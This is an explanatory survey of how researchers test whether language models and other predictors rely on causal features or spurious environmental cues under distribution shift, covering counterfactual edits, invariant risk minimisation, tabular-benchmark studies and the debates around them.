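# Do language models rely on causal features or environmental cues? Tests under distribution shift

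## Causal features, environmental features and the two kinds of edit

A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to continue a passage, classify a document or answer a question. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the examples, and the model can learn any pattern that improves the match. If the task is to tell whether a reviewer liked a film, the useful patterns include the words that express an opinion. They may also include the name of a director whose films happened to get good reviews in the training data. Both patterns give right answers as long as the director's films keep getting good reviews, so high scores during that time don't show which pattern a model depends on. Researchers want to know because a model that depends on the name will go wrong once the director makes a bad film.

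The problem is older than today's language models, and the standard illustration comes from images. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine a classifier trained to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows are in green pastures and most camels are in deserts. It fails on cows on a beach because it learned to classify landscapes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a real system for detecting pneumonia that did well on X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

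### The basic terms

The distribution of a data source is how often each combination of input and correct answer occurs in it. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is later tested or used on. Data from the training distribution are *in-distribution*, and data from any other distribution are *out-of-distribution*. The inputs may shift while their relationship to the answers stays the same, as when a review site starts to cover more horror films. The proportions of the answers may also shift, or the relationship between inputs and answers may change. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a word that used to signal dislike and then became slang for something good.

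An *environment* is a source or condition of data collection with its own distribution of inputs and answers. Arjovsky and colleagues include different locations, times and measurement conditions. Text already comes from different environments, and *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) lists encyclopaedias, news, social media and film subtitles.

A *causal feature* is a part or property of the input that determines the correct answer, so changing it can change that answer. An *environmental feature*, or environmental cue, is correlated with the correct answer in some sources of data but does not determine it. The correlation is a *spurious correlation* if it holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. The word "spurious" is slightly misleading, because the correlation is real in the data where it occurs. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes the problematic features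 as "useful in the training data but unreliable in general".

Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, give two conditions for such a correlation to arise. Some background factor must carry information about both the text and the answer in the training data, and the relationship between that factor and the answer must not be guaranteed to hold in general. Their example is a classifier that predicts a diagnosis from doctors' notes pooled across several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how often they see the condition and in writing style, including the boilerplate at the top of each note, so the boilerplate predicts the diagnosis across the pooled records. Within any single hospital it may be useless for distinguishing patients, and at a hospital outside the training set it is unlikely to help at all.

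The word "causal" needs some care because the text does not always cause the answer. A doctor's note, for example, does not cause the illness it describes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, separate tasks where the text causes the answer (a product review earns "helpful" votes) from tasks where the answer causes the text (a viewer's rating shapes what the viewer writes), and show that the two structures call for different remedies in training. The definition above covers both, since it depends only on whether changing the feature would change the right answer to the question posed about that text.

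### Causal for which task?

Whether a feature is causal or environmental depends on what is being predicted. A director's name is an environmental feature if the question is whether the reviewer liked the film, and a causal feature if the question is who directed it. Veitch and colleagues consider a model that uses a film's genre to predict its rating, and say that whether this is acceptable depends on the application. Genre may be useful to a streaming service that wants the best guess at a rating, but a studio that wants to know what its reviewers actually said should not want the model to use it.

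Researchers seldom use causation to decide whether a correlation is spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found a causal definition in only 12 (4%). The most common criterion, used in 44%, was whether the correlation carries over to unseen data. Other criteria were whether it was relevant to the task, whether it did harm, and whether a human would use it. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is in the eye of the beholder, a phrase Geirhos and colleagues had already used about which solution counts as the intended one.

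The choice of task does seem to be a matter of taste. But once the question is "did this reviewer like the film?", it is no longer a matter of taste whether swapping the director's name changes the right answer. Usually it doesn't. Some cases are harder because the right answer does depend on some of the features that researchers call spurious, as *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues.

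Relying on causal features also differs from being able to answer questions about causation. A classifier that uses the opinion words in a review relies on a causal feature, but it cannot explain why a film flopped. A language model may correctly answer that smoking causes lung cancer because that sentence is common in its training text, yet may answer differently when the question is worded in an unfamiliar way. Feder and colleagues make a related distinction between research that estimates causal effects from text and research that uses causal ideas to make ordinary predictors more reliable. The tests described below belong to the second kind.

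### A worked example

Suppose a dataset contains 500 positive and 500 negative film reviews. A certain director's name appears in 450 of the positive reviews and 50 of the negative ones. One classifier uses only the name, predicting "positive" when it is present and "negative" when it is absent. It correctly classifies the 450 positive reviews with the name and the 450 negative reviews without it, for an accuracy of 90%. Another classifier uses only the opinion expressed. It handles sarcasm and faint praise badly, and its accuracy is 85% whether or not the name is present.

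If the director then makes several bad films, the name might appear in 10% of the positive reviews and 90% of the negative ones in a fresh, balanced set of 1,000. The name classifier would correctly label only 50 positive reviews and 50 negative ones, so its accuracy would fall to 10%. The opinion classifier would stay at 85%, because the link between what reviewers think and how they write has not changed. More generally, if the name appears in a share *p* of the positive reviews and 1 − *p* of the negative ones, the name classifier's accuracy is *p*, while the opinion classifier's accuracy does not depend on *p*. Anyone who compared the two on in-distribution data would have picked the name classifier, which is the worse model whenever *p* is below 0.85.

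A classifier that combines these two yes-or-no signals to minimise its average error on the training data still follows the name every time. Among the training reviews that contain the name but look negative in opinion, about 68 are really positive (15% of 450, the ones whose opinion the classifier misreads) and about 43 are really negative (85% of 50). The best guess for these reviews is therefore "positive", against the opinion. By the same arithmetic, the best guess for a review that lacks the name but looks positive is "negative". Empirical risk minimisation, the technical term for ordinary training that makes average error on the training data as small as possible, is working as intended here.

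Something similar happens with real models. *Fine-Tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Robust Causal Representation Learning* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studies fine-tuning, in which an already trained language model is trained further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Its motivating example is a collection in which Amazon reviews tend to be positive and Yelp reviews negative, so a classifier can rely on the source and ignore the content. In one experiment, a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way scored 93% in-distribution but 49% once the distribution of the spurious feature changed. The paper's own method, which tries to isolate the causal part of the text, scored 58% on the changed data, which is an improvement but still far below 93%.

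In the film example, the name is a better predictor than the opinion on the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure and describes another kind that is harder to anticipate. Often many rules fit the training data about equally well, and accidents such as the random starting point of training decide which one the model learns. As a simple demonstration, the researchers built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data. Genetic variants come in clusters so closely correlated that any member can stand in for the rest, and each predictor used a different choice of stand-ins. All of them did comparably well on British participants. On participants classed as non-British, the results varied far more, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only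 0.135, where 1 would mean that the predictors ranked in the same order on both groups. In-distribution accuracy therefore gave almost no guidance on which predictor to pick, rather than favouring the wrong one as in the film example.

### What each edit should do

We can usefully distinguish the name classifier from the opinion classifier by editing a single review, but not by collecting more data of the same sort. Suppose the review is "Another Varga picture, and a gripping one", where Varga is the director. A *causal edit* changes a causal feature so that the correct answer changes. For example, replacing "gripping" with "tedious" changes the correct answer from positive to negative, so the prediction should change too. An *environmental edit* changes an environmental feature without changing the correct answer. For example, if we replace only "Varga" with another name, the prediction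 should stay the same.

Veitch and colleagues formalize the second requirement. Let *Z* be the factor that should not matter, and let *X*(*z*) be the text as it would have been had *Z* taken the value *z*, with all else fixed. They call a predictor *f* counterfactually invariant if changing *Z* never changes its output, so that *f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for any *z* and *z*′. After a causal edit, the prediction must change to the new correct label. If there are only two labels and the original prediction was correct, any change meets this requirement. With three or more labels, the prediction can change and still be wrong.

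A model's *reliance* on a feature is how much its prediction changes when that feature changes and the rest stay fixed. A common measure is the *flip rate*, the share of inputs on which the edit changes the answer. A model can follow or ignore each of the two kinds of edit, so four profiles are possible.

| Causal edit | Environmental edit | Example | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | Ignores | The opinion classifier | Relies on the causal feature |
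| Follows | Follows | A classifier that weighs opinion and name together | Relies on both |
| Ignores | Follows | The name classifier | Relies on the cue |
| Ignores | Ignores | A classifier that always answers "positive" | Relies on neither |

The bottom row shows why both tests are needed. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a perfect flip rate of zero on environmental edits, but it is useless. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point about regression, where a predictor that uses no features is invariant across environments but has little predictive power. The causal test is also insufficient alone. In a two-label task, a classifier that reversed its answer after any change of wording would change its answer on every causal edit, as it should, and only the environmental edits would show that it is unstable.

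Causal edits do expose the name classifier. It finds the same name before and after the edit, so it gives the same answer twice and gets exactly one review of each pair right. Feder and colleagues make the general point that a predictor that relies only on spurious correlations cannot label both the original and its edited version correctly. But even a good model can have a flip rate below 100% on causal edits, because it can make mistakes without relying on any cue. If the opinion classifier misreads 15% of the originals and, independently, 15% of the edited versions, its flip rate is 74.5%, and about 2 points of that are flips from one wrong answer to another.

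Both tests are also needed in practice, because training against one failure can worsen the other. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call a model *fickle* if its prediction changes after a small edit that preserves the correct answer, and *obstinate* if its prediction stays the same after a small edit that changes the correct answer. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, while randomly replacing words with synonyms to teach it to ignore such swaps. The share of inputs on which an attacker could change the prediction by swapping in synonyms fell from 36% to 11%, but the share on which an attacker could swap in an antonym without changing the prediction rose from 56% to 63%. Accuracy on ordinary test data hardly moved, so it would not have revealed either change. Training against both failures at once,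 by pulling the model's internal representations of synonym versions together and pushing those of antonym versions apart, reduced the antonym figure to about 35% and left the synonym figure at about 26%. The antonym figures somewhat overstate obstinacy, because not every antonym changes the correct answer.

Larger and newer models have also failed in both directions. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) swapped a pivotal word in programming problems, such as "max" for "min", and gave the edited problems to mid-2025 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. They then ran the resulting programs against the tests for the *original* problem, so a program that still passed did not reflect the edit. With the function's descriptive name left in place, 46% still passed, and the paper reports that the other 54% adapted. The 54% figure probably overstates adaptation,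 because broken programs also fail the original tests, and the models had left some 8% to 15% of the problems unsolved before any edit. Replacing the function's name with a neutral word lowered the pass rate to 34%, so some of the failures to adapt came from a name that still described the original task.

For environmental features, *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) tested how models infer gender when given added context that in theory carried no information about the answer. Every model tested changed its behaviour, and irrelevant features came to dominate the predictions.

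### Three kinds of test

Researchers mostly test whether a model relies on environmental cues by scoring it on a shifted dataset, editing single inputs, or planting a known correlation in the training data. These methods measure different things, and much confusion comes from treating a result from one as a result from another.

Scoring a model on a shifted dataset shows how much of its accuracy survives a change of conditions, which is often what a user most wants to know, but it doesn't show why accuracy fell. New reviews may differ from the old ones in how successful the director is, but also in length, slang and sarcasm. More sarcasm would lower the accuracy of the opinion classifier, even though it ignores names. Some differences may not have been recorded. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, argue that established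 ways of adjusting for a shift deal only with its observable part. The cleanest shifted datasets reverse one association and keep everything else the same, as the film example does by assumption.

With large language models, it is also hard to know whether a dataset is out-of-distribution at all. Their training text is a vast and mostly undisclosed mixture, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust because the test resembles something in that text. Because of this problem, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) starts with a toy case, a model trained from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain no typing errors, so that inputs with typing errors would certainly be new to it.

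When an edit changes only one feature of an input, any change in the prediction can be attributed to that feature. Testing an environmental feature this way does not require knowing the right answer, only that the edit does not change it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used single-input edits to test commercial sentiment classifiers on unlabelled tweets about airlines. As of late 2019, the prediction of Google's classifier changed in 20.8% of cases when one place name replaced another. In 34.6% of the tests that added an insult such as "You are lame", the classifier rated the tweet as noticeably more positive than before.

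Edits reveal only the cues that someone thought to edit, and they can change more than intended. Feder and colleagues give the example of turning American English into British English, where "colors" should clearly become "colours" but it is unclear whether "congress" should become "parliament". Almost any rewording changes a few answers, so a flip rate means little without a baseline. A flip rate also doesn't measure harm. The name classifier reverses its answer every time someone adds or removes the name, but it is still right 90% of the time as long as the old association lasts.

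*UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding cues in text classifiers, narrows the search before editing any inputs. It first examines real training examples where the cue is present but points to the wrong label. In the film example, these are the 50 negative reviews that mention the director. The name classifier labels all 50 as positive, but none of the reviews without the name. This gap suggests that the classifier may rely on the name. Edited inputs then test whether the name itself or something correlated with it is responsible.

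Planting a correlation is the only one of the three methods that shows where a model's reliance on a cue came from. Researchers tie a cue to the correct answer in the training data at a known strength, train the model, and then test it on data where the tie is absent or reversed. A comparison model, trained on data without the planted tie, shows how much of the drop in performance the tie caused. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a real experiment close to the film example. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, was fine-tuned on reviews in which any mention of ambiance went with a high rating, then tested on reviews in which it went with a lower one. Researchers can also vary the proportion of training examples that contain the planted pattern, as in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), which uses set proportions such as 10%.

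Planting a cue is informative because researchers control it, but that control also limits what they can conclude. A planted cue is usually cleaner than anything in ordinary text, and in the ambiance experiment the researchers added tags that made the correlation easier to learn. Such an experiment can show that a model will pick up a given cue under given conditions. To find out whether a model already in use has picked up the same cue from its own training data, researchers have to edit that model's inputs.

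## A three-variable regression and the case for invariance

The film example relied on everyone agreeing that the director's name was the cue. Arjovsky and colleagues offer a smaller, numerical example in which we can calculate exactly how much a cue helps prediction in one environment and hurts it in another. They use it to argue that a predictor should rely on features whose relation to the answer is the same in every environment. The argument holds in theory, but researchers have had great trouble using it to improve predictions on real data.

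### The three regressions

The first variable, *X*₁, is random noise with variance *e*². The second, *Y*, is *X*₁ plus independent noise, also with variance *e*². The third, *X*₂, is *Y* plus independent noise with variance 1. The task is to predict *Y* from the other two. *X*₁ is the causal feature because it feeds into *Y*. *X*₂ is the environmental feature. It results from *Y*, as a symptom results from an illness, so changing it directly would not change *Y*. The value of *e* differs between environments.

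Least-squares regression chooses the coefficients that make the average squared error smallest. There are three regressions to try:

- With *X*₁ alone, the coefficient is 1, whatever *e* is.
- With *X*₂ alone, the coefficient is the covariance of *X*₂ and *Y*, which is 2*e*², divided by the variance of *X*₂, which is 2*e*² + 1. That simplifies to *e*²/(*e*² + ½).
- With both, *X*₁ gets 1/(*e*² + 1) and *X*₂ gets *e*²/(*e*² + 1).

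The last pair comes from the difference *X*₂ − *X*₁, which is the sum of the noise in *Y* (variance *e*²) and the noise in *X*₂ (variance 1). The best guess at the noise in *Y* is the fraction *e*²/(*e*² + 1) of this difference, and adding that guess to *X*₁ gives the formula.

| Features used | Coefficients at *e* = 1 | Coefficients at *e* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| *X*₁ | 1 | 1 |
| *X*₂ | 0.67 | 0.95 |
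| *X*₁ and *X*₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.9 |

Only the regression on *X*₁ has the same coefficient in every environment, so it is the invariant predictor. It also matches the process that generates *Y*.

### What the environmental feature is worth

If an analyst fits the regressions at *e* = 1 and keeps the coefficients fixed as *e* changes, the predictor that uses both features is the average of *X*₁ and *X*₂. Its error is half the difference between the noise terms in *Y* and *X*₂, so its mean squared error is (*e*² + 1)/4. The causal predictor's error is the noise in *Y*, so its mean squared error is *e*².

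| Test environment | Error using *X*₁ | Error using *X*₁ and *X*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, as in training | 1 | 0.5 |
| *e* = 1, but *X*₂ is independent noise of variance 3 | 1 | 2 |
| *e* rises to 3 | 9 | 2.5 |
| *e* falls to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

In the training environment, using the environmental feature halves the error. In the second row, that feature is no longer related to *Y*, and the predictor that uses it has twice the error of the causal one. Looking at *X*₂ alone would not reveal the change, because its variance is still 3.

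The third row is less favorable to causal features. The averaging predictor's coefficients are no longer right at *e* = 3, where coefficients of 0.1 and 0.9 would reduce its error to 0.9. The causal predictor still has exactly the right coefficient, but its error is 9 because *Y* has become noisier and *X*₁ carries no information about that noise, while *X*₂ does. An invariant coefficient therefore doesn't guarantee that the error will be constant or small.

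When *e* is 1, the causal predictor wins only if the mechanism behind the environmental feature changes by enough. If the variance of the noise in *X*₂ grows from 1 to *v*, the averaging predictor's error is (1 + *v*)/4, which stays below the causal predictor's error of 1 until *v* reaches 3. When *e* is smaller, the causal predictor can win even with the mechanism unchanged, as it narrowly does in the last row. Once *e* drops below about 0.58, *X*₁ predicts *Y* so closely that averaging in *X*₂, whose noise is fixed, adds more error than it removes.

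Arjovsky and colleagues prefer the causal predictor because of its worst-case error. They allow environments that replace the equations for *X*₁ and *X*₂ with anything, as long as the noise in *Y* stays within some limit. In one such environment *X*₂ is always one million, and the averaging predictor is off by about half a million. Any predictor that gives *X*₂ some weight can fail this badly, so the causal predictor is the only one whose worst error is finite. But as long as the equation for *X*₂ stays the same, the causal predictor has an error of 1 instead of 0.5. Most of the later dispute is about whether real shifts are bad enough to justify accepting that larger error.

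### Searching for invariant features

In the example we know which feature is causal, but an analyst with real data has to infer it from a set of environments. Ordinary training on the pooled data relies mostly on the non-causal feature, *X*₂. With the two training environments in the original paper, where *e*² is 10 and 20, the pooled regression gives *X*₂ a weight of 15/16. Minimising the error in the worst training environment doesn't help either. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising some weighted average of the training errors, and minimising any such average gives *X*₂ a weight of at least 10/11. A third approach, keeping only features that have the same distribution in every environment, would discard the causal feature, *X*₁, because its variance changes with *e*.

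In 2016, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed a direct search called *invariant causal prediction*. For every subset of the features, the analyst fits a regression in each environment and tests whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors agree across environments. The method returns the features that all the passing subsets share. If the way *Y* is produced is the same in every environment and no hidden factor interferes, the full set of causes passes the test, so every feature returned must be a cause.

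This makes the method cautious, and sometimes it returns no features. In a version of the example where the noise in *Y* is fixed and only the variance of *X*₁ changes, {*X*₁} and {*X*₁, *X*₂} pass, the other subsets fail, and the method correctly returns *X*₁. If only the noise in *X*₂ changes, *Y* has the same distribution in every environment, so the empty subset passes too. It has no features in common with any other subset, so the method returns nothing. In the original example, where the noise in *Y* varies, no subset passes. The number of subsets also doubles with each added feature, and the features have to be meaningful variables, which the pixels of an image are not.

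Arjovsky and colleagues designed *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) to get around these limits. They split a model into a representation Φ, which summarises the input, and a final layer *w*, which turns the summary into a prediction. Writing *R*ₑ for the average error in environment *e*, the objective is:

minimise Σₑ *R*ₑ(*w* ∘ Φ) over Φ and *w*, subject to *w* being the best final layer for Φ in every training environment.

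A summary that keeps *X*₁ and drops *X*₂ satisfies the constraint with *w* = 1, but one that keeps both does not, because the best weights then differ between environments. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) shows that, for the usual classification loss and an unrestricted final layer, the constraint means that *Y* is independent of the environment *E* given the chosen features: *Y* ⊥ *E* | Φ(*X*). Once Φ(*X*) is known, the environment gives no further information about *Y*. For squared error, the constraint requires only that the *average* of *Y* given Φ(*X*) be the same in every environment. The regression on *X*₁ meets this weaker condition but not the stronger one, because the spread of *Y* around *X*₁ depends on *e*.

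Each constraint contains its own optimisation problem, which makes the objective very hard to solve. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraints with a penalty. It multiplies the model's output by a dummy number, set to 1, and measures how steeply the error in each environment would change if that number moved. A steep slope means the output was not optimal in that environment. For *X*₁ the slope is zero in every environment. For the average of *X*₁ and *X*₂ the squared slope is (*e*² − 1)²/4, which is zero at *e* = 1 and 16 at *e* = 3. Given any two values of *e*, only two linear predictors in this example have zero penalty, *X*₁ and the predictor that always answers zero, and the ordinary error term rules out the second.

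### Why the method disappointed

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on simulated data with ten-dimensional versions of *X*₁ and *X*₂. It recovered the true weights better than ordinary training and invariant causal prediction did in every condition they tried. But their guarantee covers only linear models, and the number of training environments it requires grows with the size of the representation. Roughly speaking, each new environment removes one degree of freedom from the false solutions. Text may have thousands of these degrees of freedom, whereas a regression with one cue has few.

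Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, made this worry precise. In their linear model, IRM can fail unless the training environments outnumber the environmental features. In the nonlinear case, they found predictors that nearly satisfy the objective on the training environments but behave like those from ordinary training when the test data differ enough, which is the situation IRM was meant for. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, examined the gap between the full objective and IRMv1, its practical version. On simple problems modelled on the original paper's examples, IRMv1 can miss the invariance and do worse in a new environment than ordinary training.

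Experiments did not favour IRM either. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who proposed IRM with two colleagues, ran a large comparison on image datasets and found that no method for generalising to new environments systematically beat ordinary training. Lopez-Paz now describes the evidence for IRM as limited. His explanation is that each example's label supplies only a few bits of information, so a great many representations fit the labels equally well.

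*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) defends IRM by suggesting that many datasets in that comparison resembled cases where the inputs shift but their relation to the answer stays the same, and where neither method has a clear advantage. IRM should do better where a hidden factor, or a feature that *Y* causes, makes that relation vary. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) supports this only in part. Its experiments planted spurious correlations in medical data. Methods in this family beat ordinary training by a significant margin only when the planted correlation was so strong that ordinary training relied on it completely and did worse than chance once it flipped. Even then, they performed well below a model trained without the planted correlation.

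The image test in the original IRM paper was of this extreme kind. Arjovsky and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that colour agreed with the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test set. The digit's shape agreed with the label in 75% of images in all three sets. Such a benchmark tests whether a method can find an invariant feature, but it provides little evidence of how often anyone will need one.

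### Sixteen tasks with hand-picked causes

IRM might fail because it cannot find the causal features, or because those features are not much use. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, separated these explanations by choosing the features by hand. They used 16 classification tasks based on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset was divided into domains (environments), so they could train a model on some and test it on others.

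Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They classed a feature as *causal* if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A wider class of *arguably causal* features also included those that plausibly affect the target, or that both affect it and are affected by it. *Anti-causal* features are ones the target affects. In the diabetes task, where the domains are racial groups, education and former smoking are causal, obesity and diet are arguably causal, and high blood pressure is anti-causal. For the main comparison, they trained about 42,000 models and selected among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, the only data a practitioner would have.

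In all 16 tasks, the models with access to every feature had the best accuracy both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, up to error bars. The arguably causal features also beat the strictly causal ones in all 16. The drop in accuracy from in-distribution to out-of-distribution was significantly smaller for all features than for causal features in 7 tasks. Causal features had the smaller drop only in predicting hospital deaths, because the models using them always predicted the more common outcome. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved out-of-distribution accuracy in all five tasks that had them.

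The models restricted to strictly causal features are a poor test of whether causal knowledge transfers to new settings. They had very few features to work with (5 of 7,491 in the hospital task and 4 of 25 for diabetes), and in 7 of the 16 tasks they did little more than predict the majority answer. The comparison with the arguably causal features is fairer. In 15 of the 16 tasks, models using those features had a drop in accuracy under distribution shift that was indistinguishable from that of the full models. This suggests that selecting causal features lowered accuracy somewhat without making it more stable.

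Nastl and Hardt also ran automatic methods, IRM and four related ones, on the eight tasks with enough training domains, and none improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified a cause in only one of the six tasks where they applied it. They also checked whether a few misclassified features could explain the outcome, by removing causal features one at a time, adding others one at a time, and drawing 500 random subsets of features per task. The one exception was a task that involved predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. Models did better in new schools without the feature that records which skill the question tests, although that skill is one of the clearest causes in the study.

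Nastl and Hardt say that none of this refutes the theory. They doubt that its assumptions hold in data of this sort, and they say it is up to its proponents to produce real benchmarks where causal methods succeed. They also point out that these findings would not surprise social scientists. A causal relationship can itself change from place to place. For example, smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California. When the relationship changes, a predictor that relies on it has no special protection against distribution shift.

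### The defenders' reply

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined Nastl and Hardt's published measurements of how much each feature's relation to the target changes between domains. In the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models, many of the features labelled causal had changed the most, including place of birth and race in the income task. Many of the non-causal features had hardly changed. If the supposed causes are unstable and the supposed cues are stable, a model that uses all the features should perform better, and these results do not test the theory.

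They see two possible explanations, that the labels are wrong or that unmeasured factors affect both the features and the target. The second seems more likely in general, since survey data rarely include all the causes of a person's income. The theory guarantees stability only for the relation between *Y* and its *complete* set of causes, so the relation between *Y* and the recorded causes may not be stable.

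Machlanski and colleagues add a simulation in which the non-causal features reverse their relation to *Y* between training and test. The causal predictor does better when the relation reverses and worse when it doesn't. This repeats the film example, and it is hard to see what it adds. It is also slightly awkward that their equation makes *Y* depend directly on the "non-causal" features. The first half of the reply is much stronger, but it undermines the advice to use causal features. If careful researchers with the literature at hand pick "causal" features that turn out to be the least stable in the table, nobody working with such tables can follow that advice.

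Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues develop the point about unmeasured factors in *When Shifts Happen*. If a hidden factor, such as the local economy, influences both the features and the outcome and differs between environments, even the relation between the outcome and its recorded causes will shift. A non-causal feature can carry information about the hidden factor, and including it can make the remaining relation more stable. Using the same three nested sets of features as Nastl and Hardt, they found that a boosted-tree model, a standard method for tabular data, scored 69.9% out-of-distribution with the causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all of them. IRM scored between 61% and 65%.

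Other researchers think the benchmarks are at fault. On many popular test sets, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. If spurious correlations were doing damage, models that exploited them more in training should do worse out of distribution. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the two accuracies rise together because these test sets contain no harmful shift in a spurious correlation, and so cannot measure robustness to one. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, add that the pattern can come from averaging over very different test examples, since a model may improve on most of them while failing on a coherent minority.

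These replies fit the regression well. *X*₂ improves predictions until something breaks its link with *Y*, so the model that uses *X*₂ will always do better on a test set where the link holds. But the replies don't establish how often such links break, which is most of what a practitioner needs to know when choosing between two models.

### A few labelled examples from the new environment

Analysts often have a little labelled data from the new environment, though the debate so far rests on the assumption that they know nothing about it. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) ask when causal knowledge still helps analysts who have such data. They study linear regression with plenty of data from the old environment and a few labelled examples from the new one.

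Their illustration extends the three-variable regression. An illness has two causes and two symptoms, and every noise term has variance 1. In the new environment, the two causes and one symptom shift by an amount *t*, while the other symptom still depends on the illness in the same way. For any *t*, a model that uses only the causes has an error of 1, and adding the stable symptom reduces it to ½. A model that uses everything has an error of 1/3 + *t*²/9, which is the lowest of the three until *t* reaches about 1.22 but grows without limit as *t* increases. The best *invariant* predictor here uses the stable symptom as well as the causes, though nothing guarantees that the symptom will remain stable.

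With a few new labelled examples, the analyst does not have to decide in advance which of these models to trust. The procedure in the paper uses the old data to train one model on each candidate set of features. It discards those that look clearly worse than a model fitted to the new examples alone, combines the rest, and then repeatedly drops any that lie too far from the combination. If the gap in error between good and bad candidates is Δ, on the order of 1/Δ new examples are enough to choose between two models, and Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can do this reliably with substantially fewer.

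When the environment has changed a lot, the models' errors differ widely, so causal knowledge helps after only a few examples. When it has changed little, the model that uses all the variables clearly outperforms the invariant ones, and the procedure falls back on it. After a medium-sized shift, the full model and the best invariant model have similar errors, and a few examples cannot separate them. In simulations of this case, the procedure did worse than the best invariant model when given four new examples, but most of that disadvantage disappeared with eight.

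In the same illustration, if the two training environments differ only in the first cause, invariant causal prediction finds that cause but misses the other, and IRM learns the same predictor as ordinary training. Both of these older methods then have unbounded error. In a test on gene-expression data, which many unmeasured factors influence, invariant causal prediction accepted no set of features, and Kostin and colleagues had to start from all 512 possible subsets.

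### What an agent must know to adapt

All the predictors considered so far keep the same coefficients when the environment changes. A more capable system might detect the change and adjust. Given that *e* has risen to 3, it should change its coefficients to 0.1 and 0.9, and given that *X*₂ has become pure noise, it should drop *X*₂. To get all such adjustments right, it would need a causal model in which *X*₁ causes *Y* and *Y* causes *X*₂.

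Richens and Everitt turned this intuition into a theorem in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). They consider an agent that makes a decision in an environment with a fixed causal structure and learns which shift has occurred. If the agent chooses optimally under a large enough set of shifts, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal structure and its probabilities for all the variables that affect the agent's success. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and improves as the agent does. Conversely, an agent with the causal model can work out the right decision for each shift.

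The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The shifts are interventions on individual variables and mixtures of these interventions, and the agent must handle a very wide range of them. Its decision must not alter the variables that determine its reward. The right decision must also depend on the environment, since otherwise an agent could succeed everywhere by always making the same decision, without learning anything. "Learning a causal model" here means that an outsider could recover the model by watching the agent's choices across many shifts. The agent need not store the model in any recognisable form.

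Given those conditions, the theorem does not conflict with the results on the 16 tabular tasks. Nastl and Hardt tested fixed predictors on one or a few natural shifts each, and the theorem does not imply that success there requires causal knowledge. It also does not justify inferring that a language model has learned what causes what because it scores well on a few shifted datasets.

### Treating the context of a question as its environment

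IRM needs training data sorted into environments, and most of the text used to train large language models isn't. Lopez-Paz proposes looking for invariance later, when the model answers a question. The paper assumes that ordinary training makes a model reproduce what is frequent. If "the capital of France is Berlin" appeared often enough in the training text, a model would assign it a high probability, and would be right to by the standard of its training. People would reject the claim because encyclopaedias, teachers and newspapers contradict it. On this view, agreement across independent sources is a better sign of truth than frequency within a single source.

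Lopez-Paz suggests that the counterpart of an environment for a language model is the context in which someone asks a question, such as a persona, an academic discipline, a framing, or a language. The procedure has four steps and an optional fifth.

1. Take a question.
2. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer, and treat its suggestions as environments.
3. Have the model answer the question once in each of these contexts, with its reasoning written out.
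4. Give the model all the answers and ask what is invariant across them. That common core is the final answer.
5. Optionally, fine-tune the model on the question and the final answer.

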